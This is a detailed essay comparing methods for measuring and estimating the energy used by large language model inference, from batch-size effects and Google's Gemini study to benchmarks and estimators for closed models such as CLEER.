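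Chung and colleagues measured 46 models in 1,858 configurations on Nvidia's H100 and its successor, the B200. Raising the batch size cut energy per token by a factor of three to five. For Qwen 3 Coder, a 30-billion-parameter model running on one B200, energy per token had nearly levelled off at a batch of 512. For DeepSeek R1, a much larger model spread over eight B200s, it was still falling at the largest batch that fitted in memory. *TokenPowerBench* found the same pattern of diminishing savings on H100s with batches from 32 to 1,024. Energy per token for a 70-billion-parameter model fell by about a quarter between 32 and 256, and more slowly after that.

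Memory often limits batch size. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT OSS 120B fits on a single H100, but leaves room for a batch of only 64. Two H100s can hold a batch of 2,048, and the best configuration with two used 68% less energy per token than the best with one. The B200 has more than twice the memory of an H100, so one was enough and a second only added overhead. Operators can also fit larger batches by shrinking the cache that each request uses.

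Batch size can decide which of two models looks more efficient. Chung and colleagues compared models stored in 16-bit numbers with the same models in an 8-bit format. With batches of 8 to 16, the 8-bit version used more energy in all seven comparisons, by a median of 30%. With batches of 65 to 256, it used less in eleven out of twelve. The 8-bit format involves less arithmetic and less data but needs extra conversion steps, and a small batch doesn't give the GPU enough work for the savings to outweigh them. Someone testing one request at a time could easily choose the wrong version for a busy service.

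Large batches also make each user wait longer for the next token, so an operator who promises quick answers has to use smaller batches and more energy per request. The rest of the server can also limit batch size. When prompts include images or video, the CPUs have to prepare them first. In tests by Chung and colleagues, image prompts raised GPU energy per token by a factor of 1.1 to 5.2, and video prompts by 1.3 to 15. In the 8-billion-parameter model they examined closely, the GPU had spare memory and was waiting for the CPUs.

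### Dividing a batch among unequal requests

So far every request has been the same size. Now suppose a server uses 10,000 joules to answer ten requests, nine with answers of 100 tokens and one with an answer of 4,100. Dividing the energy equally among the requests gives 1,000 joules each. Dividing it by output tokens gives 2 joules per token, so the short answers get 200 joules each and the long one gets 8,200. The second method is closer to how the hardware used the energy, but no sensor can measure each request's share, because all ten ran on the same chip at the same time.

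Counting input and output tokens equally would be worse. In an experiment by Vellaisamy and colleagues with a very small model and 4,000-token prompts, each request used nearly 70 joules before its answer began, or less than 0.02 joules per input token. Each output token used about 0.6 joules, more than thirty times as much. The ratio will differ for other models and batch sizes, but a company that estimates energy from the total number of tokens will still overestimate the energy used by people who paste in long documents and underestimate it for people who ask for long essays.

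*Cached prompts* complicate the division further. Many requests to a chatbot begin with the same text, such as the operator's standing instructions or a document that the user asks several questions about. A server can store the intermediate results for that text and reuse them, so that prefill covers only the new part. If 3,000 of the 4,000 input tokens were already in the cache, and prefill energy is proportional to the tokens processed, prefill energy would fall from 70 joules to about 18. This would cut the energy of the whole request by 41% with a 100-token answer, from about 129 joules to 76, but by only 14% with a 500-token answer.

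The energy used to process the shared text the first time still has to be assigned to requests. Assigning it all to the first request makes that request appear to use much more energy than the later ones, so it makes more sense to spread it over every request that uses the cached text. The stored results also take up memory that could have held a larger batch. Dividing the whole server's energy use over a day by the number of requests avoids both problems but doesn't show how much energy caching saved.

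### Long answers and reasoning

Output length affects energy per request more than anything else an ordinary user controls. Chung and colleagues ran Qwen 3 32B on one B200 GPU with reasoning mode off for chat and on for graduate-level science questions.

| | Chat | Science questions with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Average output tokens | 627 | 7,035 |
| Largest batch | 512 | 128 |
| GPU energy per token | 0.151 J | 0.312 J |
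| GPU energy per answer | 95 J (0.03 Wh) | 2,192 J (0.61 Wh) |

The answers with reasoning used 23 times as much energy as the chat replies but had only 11 times as many tokens, so each token took about twice as much energy. The difference comes from memory. Long answers build up large caches, so only a quarter as many fit in a batch, and the smaller batch multiplies energy per token by about 1.4. Even at the same batch size of 128, each token of a long answer used about 1.5 times as much energy as a token of a chat reply.

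A long prompt also increases the energy needed to generate the answer. Solovyeva and Castor ran ten models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on programming tasks and separated the energy used in prefill from that used in decode. When prefill used more energy, each token in decode used more as well, by between 1.3% and 51.8% depending on the model. *TokenPowerBench* assumes that the compute needed for each new token doesn't depend on the length of the prompt, which these results suggest is only roughly true. Solovyeva and Castor ran each trial once, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the direction of the effect.

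Three of the ten models kept generating text after they had finished the program, which Solovyeva and Castor call babbling. Cutting off this extra text saved 44% to 89% of the energy with no loss of accuracy. Energy per token might still have risen, because the energy used to process the prompt would have been spread over fewer tokens.

The serving software also affects energy use, and its effect differs between the two phases. *TokenPowerBench* reports that vLLM and TensorRT-LLM, two programs built for serving many users, used about three times as much energy in prefill as Transformers and DeepSpeed. But over the whole run, they used 25% to 40% less energy per token than Transformers. A service that reads long documents and gives one-word answers may therefore not save as much energy as a chatbot would.

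### Machines on standby

A measurement taken only on busy servers misses the energy used by servers that are running but receive no requests. Suppose an operator runs ten of the invented servers, seven at full load and three on standby in case of a surge. The seven busy servers draw 35,000 watts and answer 140 requests a second, and the three on standby draw 6,000 watts and answer none. The energy per request is 250 joules if the operator counts only the busy servers and 293 joules, or 17% more, if it counts all ten.

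Outsiders can't see how much capacity a company holds in reserve, and it probably varies a lot. A new product with unpredictable traffic needs more spare machines per user than an established one, and so does a rarely used model that has to stay loaded.

### How Google measured a Gemini prompt

Google's study of its Gemini assistant, published in August 2025, is the most complete public measurement that covers standby machines. Its figure for the median text prompt in May 2025 is 0.24 Wh. Elsworth and colleagues metered the real service and calculated the energy per prompt from those measurements, which avoided the guesses about batch size and traffic that a laboratory test would have required.

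They listed every model that served the Gemini app, including the smaller ones that classify and route prompts, and matched each model to the machines that ran it. They measured power at the power supplies of the trays that hold the accelerators and the host processors, so the readings don't depend on the chips' own sensors. For each machine and each hour they also recorded how long the machine was assigned to the model (t_total) and how much of that time it sat idle (t_idle). The calculation then runs as follows:

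E_total = Σ P_total × t_total × PUE

E_idle = Σ P_idle × t_idle

E_overhead = Σ P_total × t_total × (PUE − 1)

The team subtracted idle and overhead energy from the total to get the energy of the active machines, then split it between accelerators and host in proportion to their power. They divided each part by the number of prompts over a day or longer to get energy per prompt. Over that long a period, prompts already under way at the start or unfinished at the end make no real difference.

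The same study gives a narrower figure of 0.10 Wh, calculated to resemble a typical benchmark. It counts only the accelerators in the tenth of data centres with the lowest energy per prompt. Counting accelerators across the whole fleet raises the figure to 0.14 Wh, and adding the host, the standby machines and the building raises it to 0.24 Wh. Even those lowest-energy data centres use 0.17 Wh when everything is included.

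Elsworth and colleagues chose those data centres for their low energy per prompt, to represent well-used machines. But a site could also have low energy per prompt because it had newer chips or easier questions, so the increase from 0.10 to 0.14 probably overstates the effect of utilisation alone.

An earlier analysis in *MIT Technology Review* doubled the GPU energy to account for everything else, whereas Google's ratio of total to accelerator energy is 1.72. But Google has unusually efficient buildings and designs its own servers, so doubling might well be the better estimate for a company in an average data centre.

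### What the median hides

To calculate the energy used by Google's "median prompt", Elsworth and colleagues found the average energy per prompt for each model, ranked the models from lowest to highest, and counted up through the prompts until they reached the halfway point. The reported figure is the average for the model that served that halfway prompt, not the median of individually measured prompts, as most readers would assume.

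Suppose, for example, that 55% of prompts go to a small model averaging 0.24 Wh, 35% to a larger one averaging 1 Wh, and 10% to a reasoning model averaging 10 Wh. The median by this method is 0.24 Wh, but the mean is 1.48 Wh, about six times as much. Multiplying the median by the number of prompts would miss more than four-fifths of the electricity. If the small model's share then fell to 45% and the larger one's rose to 45%, the median would rise to 1 Wh, while the mean would rise by only 5%.

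Elsworth and colleagues defend using the median because a few prompts, served by little-used models or with very many tokens, use a disproportionate amount of energy and make the mean unstable. This justifies using the median to describe a typical user, but not leaving out the mean. Those few prompts may account for much of the energy, and only the mean can be multiplied by the number of prompts to get the total. The figure also covers only text prompts, not image or video generation.

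Elsworth and colleagues divide the 33-fold fall in Google's energy per median prompt into a factor of 23 from better models and 1.4 from busier machines. Some of the factor of 23 may come from a different model serving the median prompt, since Google lists smaller models trained to imitate its larger ones among the reasons for the gain. That is a real saving for a user who got the same quality of answer, but it doesn't mean that any particular model became 23 times more efficient. Emissions per prompt fell further, by a factor of 44, partly because Google counts the clean electricity it has contracted for.

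Chung and colleagues call the study's scope the most comprehensive so far, but object that its measurements come from internal systems and so don't generalise well. The objection is fair, though it applies to any company that measures its own service. A more practical problem is that Google published the figure without token counts, model names or batch sizes. Without the length of the median answer, readers can't tell whether 0.24 Wh reflects an efficient system or a short reply.

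### ML.ENERGY

Public benchmarks give those details, but they test models outside a real service. ML.ENERGY, a project based at the University of Michigan, tries to copy the conditions of a busy service. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025) describes software that runs each model in many configurations, varying the GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size, and measures each with Zeus. A user then sets a limit on how long an answer may take, and the benchmark picks the configuration that meets that limit with the least energy.

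For language models, the benchmark counts GPU energy only while the batch stays full, which excludes the start and end of the test, when the GPU is partly busy. It divides this energy by the number of tokens generated in that period. The energy per output token therefore includes the energy used to read prompts.

In February, ML.ENERGY's *Release* (2026) announced version 3.0, which added reasoning tasks, newer models such as GPT OSS and DeepSeek R1, and the B200. Chung and colleagues, who belong to the project, report an average of 184 joules (0.05 Wh) of GPU energy per chat answer and 4,625 joules (1.28 Wh) per answer with reasoning. Generating one video took 26 kilojoules to 1.16 megajoules (7 to 322 Wh), depending mostly on its resolution and number of frames.

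These averages use the lowest-energy configuration for each model on the B200, so they are closer to a best case than to normal service. An operator with a strict limit on waiting time, or with too few requests to fill a batch of 512, will use more energy. At equal limits on the delay between tokens, the B200 used less energy than the H100 in 63 of 72 language-model comparisons, with a median saving of 35%, but in the worst case it used 53% more.

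### AI Energy Score

AI Energy Score, a project led by Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face and Boris Gamazaychikov of Salesforce, aims to rate models' energy use as simply as a refrigerator's energy label does. It covers ten tasks, from text generation to speech recognition. A model processes 1,000 inputs one at a time in each of ten runs per task. CodeCarbon records the energy used by the GPUs, processors and memory, but only the GPU energy counts towards the score. Text models run on H100 GPUs and fall into three size classes.

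Fixing the batch size at one makes the test repeatable and keeps the choice of batch size from favouring any model. It also leaves the GPU mostly idle, and Elsworth et al. and Chung et al. object that this inflates the energy figures. The comparison of 8-bit and 16-bit versions shows that the inflation differs between models, so it can also change their ranking.

The December 2025 AI Energy Score leaderboard lists Llama 3.1 8B at 17.4 Wh per 1,000 queries, or about 63 joules per query. *GreenBench* reports 4 joules per token for a data-centre GPU serving one user. At that rate, 63 joules would be enough for about sixteen tokens, so the text-generation test probably requires very short answers.

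That would help explain the project's best-known result. *The rise of AI reasoning models comes with a big energy tradeoff* (Metz and Bass, 2025) reports that models with reasoning used 30 times more energy on average than models without it. Some gaps were far larger. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus went from about 18 Wh per 1,000 prompts without reasoning to 9,462 Wh with it, a factor of more than 500. OpenAI's largest GPT OSS model used 5,313 Wh with reasoning set to low and 8,504 Wh with it set to high.

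Yang and Armour found an average factor of only 3.7, and Chung and colleagues found 23 for Qwen 3 32B. Yang and Armour changed only the thinking setting, while Chung and colleagues also changed the questions, from chat to difficult science. In the AI Energy Score, the baseline is probably a reply of a few words, which makes the factor large. For someone deciding whether to switch reasoning on for a given question, 3.7 is the better guide, although the increase will be much larger if the question needed only a one-line answer.

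The star ratings can mislead because the method divides the range between the lowest and highest energy into five equal bands, so a single extreme model can stretch all of them. On the December leaderboard, Microsoft's phi-4 has one star at 28.7 Wh per 1,000 queries, while Google's gemma-3-4b, in the same class, has four stars despite using more energy, at 34.4 Wh. The project tested phi-4 in February 2025 and gemma-3-4b in December, when one IBM model used 81.8 Wh and widened the bands. The stars match bands drawn separately for each round of tests, although under the published method, older models should be re-rated at every update. Buyers should compare the watt-hours rather than the stars.

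### TokenPowerBench

*TokenPowerBench*, from Texas Tech University and its partners, measures the power draw of the whole server as well as its GPUs. It labels each sample as prefill or decode and adds up the energy of each phase. The tests cover models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and prompts of up to 10,000 tokens, run on servers with four H100s each.

Lengthening the prompt from about 2,000 to 10,000 tokens roughly tripled energy per token for Llama 3 70B. The increase looked nearly the same in the GPU readings as in the whole-server readings, so the GPUs used most of the extra energy. Storing the 405-billion-parameter Llama model in an 8-bit format cut energy per token by about 30%, more than the median saving Chung and colleagues found at large batch sizes.

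*TokenPowerBench* wrongly describes energy per token as growing faster than the number of parameters in the Llama 3 family. From 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, a 70-fold increase, energy per token rose only 7.3 times. The paper's prefill and decode labels apply to the whole GPU, so they can't separate the two phases under continuous batching, when one request can be in prefill while others decode.

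### Why similar models get different figures

| Source | Energy included | Batch | Example result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsworth and colleagues | Accelerators, host, standby machines, building | Real traffic | 0.24 Wh per median text prompt |
| ML.ENERGY | GPUs | Many sizes tested; lowest energy chosen | 0.05 Wh per chat answer, 1.28 Wh with reasoning |
| AI Energy Score | GPUs (others recorded but not scored) | One | 0.017 Wh per query for Llama 3.1 8B |
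| *TokenPowerBench* | Whole server | 32 to 1,024 | About 30% less energy in 8-bit format for Llama 3.1 405B |

Elsworth and colleagues found that two of these methods, both based on real measurements, gave sixfold different results for Llama 3.1 70B. One gave about 580 prompts per kilowatt-hour, or 1.7 Wh per prompt, and the other about 3,600, or 0.28 Wh per prompt.

Two 32-billion-parameter models from Alibaba's Qwen family show how batch size can affect energy per request. On the AI Energy Score leaderboard, QwQ-32B-Preview used 54.6 Wh per 1,000 queries, or 196 joules each. In tests by Chung and colleagues, Qwen 3 32B used 95 joules for a chat answer of 627 tokens. QwQ-32B-Preview therefore used about twice the energy for what was probably a much shorter answer. It processed one query at a time on an H100, while Qwen 3 32B ran on a newer chip in batches of up to 512.

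Some differences are easy to correct. According to Elsworth and colleagues, AI Energy Score suggests adding 30% to GPU energy for the processors and memory, then multiplying by a PUE of 1.2, for a total factor of 1.56. This leaves out standby machines but covers most of the overhead in Google's factor of 1.72. Batch size has no such factor, because the correction depends on the model, the chip and the length of the answers. A figure measured at a batch size of one can't be converted to a realistic batch size without another experiment.

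### How few studies look beyond the server

Most research papers omit even the easy corrections. In *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference*, Masthan Ali, Danish and colleagues (2026) searched four databases, screened 2,537 papers and kept 123 that tested ways to save energy in inference.

| What the study reports | Studies out of 123 |
|---|---|
| Energy use | 61 |
| Power | 57 |
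| Energy per token | 24 |
| Energy per request | 18 |
| Carbon | 21 |
| PUE, water or other infrastructure measures | 5 |

A study can appear in more than one row.

The low number for carbon is a smaller problem than it seems. The review left out papers that only compare models and kept those that propose or test a way to save energy. Comparing two methods on one server requires neither a grid intensity nor a PUE. Problems arise when someone uses a joules-per-token figure from such a paper as the footprint of a service.

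More worryingly, 63 of the 123 studies don't name the tool they used to measure energy. Only six used an external power meter. Masthan Ali and colleagues count the other 117 as relying on software alone, but there is no way to know this for the studies that name no tool. Some of these propose new chips, whose energy figures may well come from simulation.

The tests also differ from current use. Masthan Ali and colleagues found 29 studies that used question-answering and reasoning tests, 11 that used code generation, six that used long contexts and two that used images or other media. Energy per token rises most when long contexts fill the memory and shrink the batch, so a figure from a short-question benchmark is likely to be too low for a coding agent that rereads a large project at every step.

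## Estimating the energy of models that outsiders cannot meter

Most public benchmarks cover open-weight models, because researchers can run them on a server with a power sensor. Claude, GPT and Gemini run only on machines that their makers or cloud partners control. The University of Michigan's *AI energy use* (2026) explains that companies can use the university's metering software on their own private models, but outsiders can't use it on models in someone else's data centre.

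Someone who sends a question to a closed model can observe the length of the answer, its speed and its price. They have to guess the chip, the size of the model and the number of requests sharing the machine. The methods below differ mainly in which of these they estimate and how.

### Nameplate power

The simplest method divides a server's nameplate power, the maximum on its data sheet, by the rate at which it can process tokens. The statistician Hadley Wickham did this for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, in *What's the environmental impact of my AI usage?* (2026).

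He assumed a server with eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips at 1.4 kilowatts each, plus 1.5 kilowatts for everything else. He took the throughput from a public benchmark, about 6,000 tokens a second per chip, or 48,000 for the server. He also assumed the server is 75% busy and the building has a PUE of 1.25, slightly worse than the 1.09 to 1.17 that Amazon, Google and Microsoft report.

| Step | Wickham | Corrected |
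|---|---|---|
| Server at full power | 12.7 kW | 12.7 kW |
| With cooling and power losses | 15.9 kW | 15.9 kW |
| Average draw at 75% load | 17.5 kW | 13.1 kW |
| Tokens in a 30-day month | 93 billion | 93 billion |
| Electricity in the month | 12,600 kWh | 9,400 kWh |
| Energy per million tokens | 0.14 kWh | 0.10 kWh |

The correction is needed because Wickham counted idle power twice. He assumed that a GPU draws about 30% of its full power when idle, so a server at 75% load uses 10% more energy per token than one at full load. He added that 10% to the server's power, then also divided by the smaller number of tokens. As a result, his server draws more power at 75% load than at full load, when it should draw 82.5% as much.

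A mistake of a third is small next to the uncertainty in throughput. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports two results that the benchmarking consortium MLCommons published in November for Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin NVL72 system. With 1,536 requests at once, the system produced 48,929 output tokens a second, but one request in ten waited more than nine seconds for its first token. With five requests, it produced 804 tokens a second, and nine in ten requests received their first token within 0.2 seconds. Even if power fell to 30% of the maximum in the five-request test, energy per token would be 18 times as high as in the larger test. Anyone using a nameplate estimate has to choose a throughput between those two figures, and only the operator knows the actual one.

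Wickham then extended the estimate to closed models by assuming that energy use is proportional to price. In an earlier post, *How much do tokens really cost?* (2026), he calls Kimi K3 a reasonable proxy for a solid frontier model. He pays $0.69 per million tokens for it, which gives about 0.20 kWh per dollar. He spent $5,871 on coding agents over about six months, so he estimates that they used roughly 1,200 kWh, or about 900 with the correction. He admits that assuming rational prices is "probably not very reasonable".

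He paid about $1.73 per million tokens for Anthropic's Fable 5, so its estimated energy per token under this method is 2.5 times that of Kimi K3. Some of the price difference is probably profit, since several companies compete to host Kimi K3 but Anthropic alone sets the price of Fable 5. If each of the roughly six billion tokens he used had needed only as much energy as a Kimi K3 token, his original estimate of 1,200 kWh would have been about 840 kWh.

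### Formulas that start from the model's size

Parametric methods fit a formula to measurements of open models, then apply it to a closed one. Johnson's short formula is a convenient example:

E = 0.15 × (T_in + 4 × T_out) × √N × PUE

E is the energy in joules, T_in and T_out are the numbers of input and output tokens, and N is the number of parameters in billions. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with 100 input tokens, 300 output tokens and a PUE of 1.2, the formula gives about 4,700 joules, or 1.3 Wh.

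Because of the square root, a model four times as large uses twice the energy per token. This is close to what *TokenPowerBench* measured in the Llama 3 family, where a 70-fold increase in size raised energy per token 7.3 times, compared with the 8.4 times predicted by the square root. But Johnson also gives a longer formula that raises N to the power 0.75. Going from 7 billion to 405 billion parameters multiplies the energy by 21 in the longer formula and by 7.6 in the shorter one, an almost threefold difference even when N is known.

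For closed models, N is unknown. EcoLogits, an open-source Python library, estimates the energy used by each call a program makes to a commercial model. It calculates energy per output token from the number of active parameters, because a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Its developers have inferred the sizes of closed models from leaks, prices and open models of similar quality, and they enter a range when they are unsure. If that range ran from 100 to 400 billion active parameters and energy rose in proportion to size, the highest estimate for a single answer would be four times the lowest. Inferring size from price also has the same weakness as Wickham's method.

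Pathania, Mehra and colleagues (2026), in *SEALing the Gap*, criticise EcoLogits for counting only the decode phase, which would give prompts of 100 tokens and 100 billion tokens the same estimated emissions. This omission matters little for a short chat but a great deal for coding agents. Output made up less than 1% of the tokens in Wickham's six months of use. Most of the other tokens came from a cache and needed much less computation, though still some.

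Pathania and colleagues at Accenture built an alternative called SEAL that covers both prefill and decode. They merged two public leaderboards, one of energy use and one of answer quality, into 3,042 observations and trained regression models on them. The inputs include token counts, model size, GPU type, delay per token and two quality scores. For models within the size range of the data, up to 111 billion parameters, the average error was 7% for decode and 5% for prefill. For larger models, it rose to 32% for decode and 25% for prefill. Many leading models are probably in this larger group, where the higher errors apply.

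They also compared SEAL's estimates with another team's measurements of two small Llama 2 models and reported errors of 19.5% and 16.0%. They calculated these errors by dividing the difference by the average of the estimate and the measurement. Dividing by the measurement alone, as is usual, gives errors of 21.6% and 17.4%.

The conditions of the test matter more than its error. The 7-billion-parameter model used 350 joules to produce 64 tokens, or about 5.5 joules per token. Chung and colleagues measured 0.15 joules per token for a model more than four times the size, running on a newer chip that processed 512 requests at once. A formula that accurately reproduces the higher figure will greatly overestimate the energy use of a busy commercial service.

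### Timing the answers

A closed model's speed is public, because anyone with an account can time it. Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues (2025), in *How Hungry is AI?*, used this to estimate the energy of 30 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They treat a request as occupying a share of a server for as long as the answer takes:

energy = (output tokens ÷ tokens per second + time to first token) × power share × PUE

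*How Hungry is AI?* estimates the energy of a request from how long it takes and its share of a server's power. The time comes from speeds and delays in published tests of each company's service. For the power share, the paper sorts models into five size classes and assigns each class one to eight GPUs. It puts flagship models of undisclosed size in the largest class, which uses all eight GPUs in an H100 server at 45% to 60% of maximum power, and assumes that eight requests share the server. Each request then draws about 650 watts of a server rated at 10,200 watts, or about 730 watts with the PUE of Microsoft's data centres. The estimate for a short GPT-4o answer of 300 tokens is 0.42 Wh, which is about two seconds at that power.

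For a prompt of 10,000 tokens with a 1,500-token answer, the estimates ranged from 0.34 Wh for Llama 3.2 1B to 39 Wh for OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

The weakest assumption is the batch size of eight requests. Jegham and colleagues justify it by noting that most services return the first token within a second, which earlier studies link to batches of 4 to 16. Newer systems can process far more requests at once at acceptable speeds. If 64 requests share the server, each uses a much smaller share of the power, and dividing by eight overstates the energy per request several times over.

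Estimates based on speed can also get the direction of a change wrong. If a company halves its batch size to give customers faster answers, energy per answer rises because fewer requests share the machine, but the formula reports a fall because each answer takes less time. This may have affected the estimates for two of Meta's models. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B have the same number of parameters, but their estimates for a short answer are 1.10 Wh and 0.25 Wh. The difference could come from a better chip, better software or a smaller batch. If it came from a smaller batch, the faster service would have used more energy.

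The estimate for GPT-4o mini has a similar problem. OpenAI's service ran it more slowly than the larger GPT-4o, so Jegham and colleagues inferred that it runs on older A100 chips. They supported this with a statistical test comparing the energy they had calculated for OpenAI's service and for Microsoft's. They had calculated that energy from the speeds, so the test shows only that the two services run at different speeds. OpenAI might equally have packed more requests onto each machine to keep down the cost of serving a low-priced model. The finding that GPT-4o mini uses about 20% more energy than GPT-4o on long prompts depends on the chip guess, and I would not expect metered measurements to confirm it.

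The method also leaves out idle machines, which pushes the estimates down, though probably by less than the small batch pushes them up.

### Modelling a full server

Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, all of them Microsoft employees, assume that the server is full. They divide its power by its total throughput and multiply by the length of the answer:

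E = PUE × P × L ÷ (3.6 × TPS)

E is the energy in watt-hours, P is the server's power in kilowatts, L is the number of output tokens and TPS is the number of tokens the server produces per second for all its users combined. The 3.6 converts kilojoules to watt-hours. A server drawing 7.1 kilowatts at a PUE of 1.2 and producing 2,300 tokens a second would use 0.31 Wh for a 300-token answer.

The team replaced most of these single numbers with distributions. Server power centres on 70% of the nameplate, the level earlier studies found for busy inference servers, and mostly falls between 40% and 90%. (The same adjustment would lower Wickham's estimate further.) PUE mostly falls between 1.05 and 1.40. Answer lengths have a median of 300 tokens and a long tail. Throughput comes from Nvidia's published tests of open models on H100 servers. The team then drew 10,000 random combinations of these values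 and calculated the energy for each.

For three open models with more than 200 billion parameters, which stand in for commercial flagships, the median energy per query was 0.31 Wh, and the middle half of the results ran from 0.16 to 0.60 Wh. When the median output was 5,000 tokens, a length typical of reasoning, the median energy was 3.91 Wh and the middle half ran from 2.15 to 7.05 Wh.

That range mainly describes how much queries differ. Most of it comes from the lengths of the answers, whose middle half runs from 129 to 618 tokens. It is not an error bar, and it gives little indication of how far the median could be wrong if, for example, the real servers were half empty.

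Multiplying this median by the number of queries would understate the total, as it would with Google's median. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a billion such queries a day would use 0.73 gigawatt-hours, or 0.73 Wh each, including a factor of 1.31 for uneven demand, spare machines and networking. Without that factor, the mean is still about 0.56 Wh, nearly twice the median, because long answers use so much of the energy. If one query in ten were a long reasoning query, the total would rise to 1.7 gigawatt-hours.

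The full-server assumption is more realistic for a popular chatbot than for a rarely used model. The formula also ignores the energy used to read the prompt, which is 500 tokens long in the main analysis. Oviedo and colleagues acknowledge that this simplification fails for very long prompts, such as 100,000 tokens, although caching reduces the error. They also assume that throughput stays constant during very long answers. It usually falls, so their energy estimates for reasoning are probably too low.

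### CLEER: open models as stand-ins

The newest method, CLEER (Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range), measures open models and uses them as proxies for closed ones. The Sustainable AI Group released it in September 2026 with a technical report, a dataset and a dashboard. The group tested more than 20 open models, from 20 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, in over 2,400 runs covering more than 425 million tokens. It varied the hardware, the batch size, the serving software and the way the model was split across chips. The largest of these models is 25 times the size of the largest in SEAL's data, so CLEER relies much less on extrapolation.

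According to the Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard*, the method then matches each closed model to the open models closest to it in observed performance and estimates its energy use from their measured power curves. If performance means speed, the method would work as in this invented example. Suppose a closed model answers at 80 tokens a second, and a similar open model reaches that speed when 64 requests share a server drawing 8 kilowatts. The server produces 5,120 tokens a second, so each token uses about 1.6 joules. Jegham and colleagues would have assumed a batch of eight, but here the batch size comes from a test.

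Matching doesn't fully solve the problem, because different systems can look the same from outside. A model twice the size on chips twice as fast might also answer at 80 tokens a second while using a different amount of energy. CLEER calibrates its estimates against the few figures that companies have disclosed, which should limit the error in the overall level, but agreement with those figures is then no longer independent evidence that the method works.

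Gemini needs a separate method because it runs on TPUs, which the researchers can't meter. CLEER starts from Google's published accelerator energy for a median prompt, 0.14 Wh. It then projects energy for each Gemini model from the model's observed performance, published TPU power figures and assumptions about how Google deploys it, using a simulation to propagate the uncertainty. Google didn't publish the length of the median prompt or which model answered it, so converting the figure to energy per token requires another assumption. The figure also dates from May 2025, and Google's energy per prompt had been falling fast. The Gemini estimates are therefore probably less reliable than the others, and comparisons between Gemini and GPT or Claude need particular caution.

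The spread of more than thirtyfold between models and the one comparison in five in which the cheaper model uses more energy both come from CLEER. Its other main findings are:

- The more capable tiers, such as Claude Opus, use nearly four times as much energy on average as lighter ones, such as Claude Haiku.
- For one model, a typical agentic session uses 27 times as much energy as a typical chat session, and a heavy one more than 100 times as much.
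- A model's release date has no meaningful relationship with its energy use.

The thirtyfold spread comes from giving every model an identical workload with the same number of tokens, drawn from public records of chats and coding-agent sessions. The comparison therefore leaves out differences in how much text each model generates for the same task. A model with low energy per token could still use more energy to finish a job if it generates long reasoning. Most of the spread is probably real, because it is much wider than the roughly fivefold disagreement among the methods in this section on a single model.

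The one-in-five figure is less certain. If each energy estimate could be off by a factor of two, models with similar energy use can easily be ranked in the wrong order, which would tend to add false reversals. The finding is still a reason to doubt Wickham's assumption about price, especially when comparing two particular models.

The dashboard also includes the host computer, idle capacity and building overhead. Its default PUE of 1.45 is 24% to 33% above what the three largest cloud companies report, and its default electricity source is on-site gas at 640 g/kWh. Users can change both. The defaults raise the absolute numbers but do not change the ratios between models.

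### One open model, five answers

Llama 3.1 405B is a useful test of these methods because its size is public and researchers have measured its energy use. According to the software developer Simon Willison, reporters at *MIT Technology Review* used Llama models as stand-ins in 2025 after OpenAI, Anthropic and Google declined to give them useful figures. Their figure for the 405B model was 6,706 joules per response.

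| Source | Output tokens | Energy per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Jegham and colleagues, from speed | 300 | 1.99 Wh |
| *MIT Technology Review*, GPU measurement doubled | Not given | 1.86 Wh |
| Johnson's short formula | 300 | 1.31 Wh |
| Oviedo and colleagues, full server | 300 (median) | 0.39 Wh |
| ML.ENERGY, GPUs only, measured | 367 (average) | 0.21 Wh |

Jegham and colleagues' figure is five times that of Oviedo and colleagues, and almost all of the gap comes from how many users share the server. The higher figure implies an answer that takes nearly ten seconds, or about 31 tokens a second for each user. With eight users, the server produces about 250 tokens a second, compared with the roughly 1,800 implied by the lower figure.

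The measurement supports the lower figure for a busy service. Multiplying ML.ENERGY's 0.21 Wh by 1.72, Google's ratio of total to accelerator energy, gives 0.36 Wh. A host with few customers for such a large model might still use closer to 2 Wh.

### What companies have said about ChatGPT and Mistral

Estimates for ChatGPT agree much better. Jegham and colleagues give 0.42 Wh for a short GPT-4o answer. The research organisation Epoch AI counted arithmetic operations and estimated about 0.3 Wh for 500 output tokens, and Oviedo and colleagues' median for large models is 0.31 Wh. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh. Adolf (2026) concludes in *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* that an ordinary chatbot answer uses about a third of a watt-hour. An often-repeated 2023 figure of 2.9 Wh was calculated without batching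 and is almost certainly far too high for an ordinary question.

A third of a watt-hour is a sensible order of magnitude for a short chat in 2025, but the agreement between the estimates is partly luck. The batch of eight appears to overstate Llama 405B's energy about fivefold. If it did the same for GPT-4o, the true figure would be under 0.1 Wh. Epoch AI and the Microsoft team both rely on guesses that GPT-4o has roughly 200 billion parameters or more. The Microsoft team also compares Altman's figure, which is an average, with its own median. Its mean of 0.56 Wh would be a fairer comparison, and is 65% higher than Altman's figure.

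Altman didn't say what the figure covers. Hugging Face's *What kind of environmental impacts are AI companies disclosing?* points out that the length of an average query, its modality and the model behind it are all unknown. The figure can't show whether ChatGPT uses less energy than a competitor, or which of OpenAI's own models uses the least. It is also unclear whether OpenAI measured or estimated it.

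The French company Mistral went further in July 2025 with an environmental report prepared with the consultancy Carbone 4 and France's environment agency, ADEME. Outside reviewers checked the report, which makes it more credible than a sentence in a blog post, but Hugging Face still gave it only a B.

### Errors that better disclosure would remove

Averaging several estimates won't remove their errors, because many of them push in a known direction.

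| Assumption | Effect on the estimate | Disclosure that would replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Few requests share the server | Too high for a busy service | Average energy per token across the real service |
| The server is always full | Too low for a quiet service | The same average, with standby machines included |
| The server draws nameplate power | Too high | Metered server energy |
| Reading the prompt costs nothing | Too low for long documents and agents | Separate figures for input, cached and output tokens |
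| Closed models have a guessed size or chip | Either way | Measured energy for each named model |
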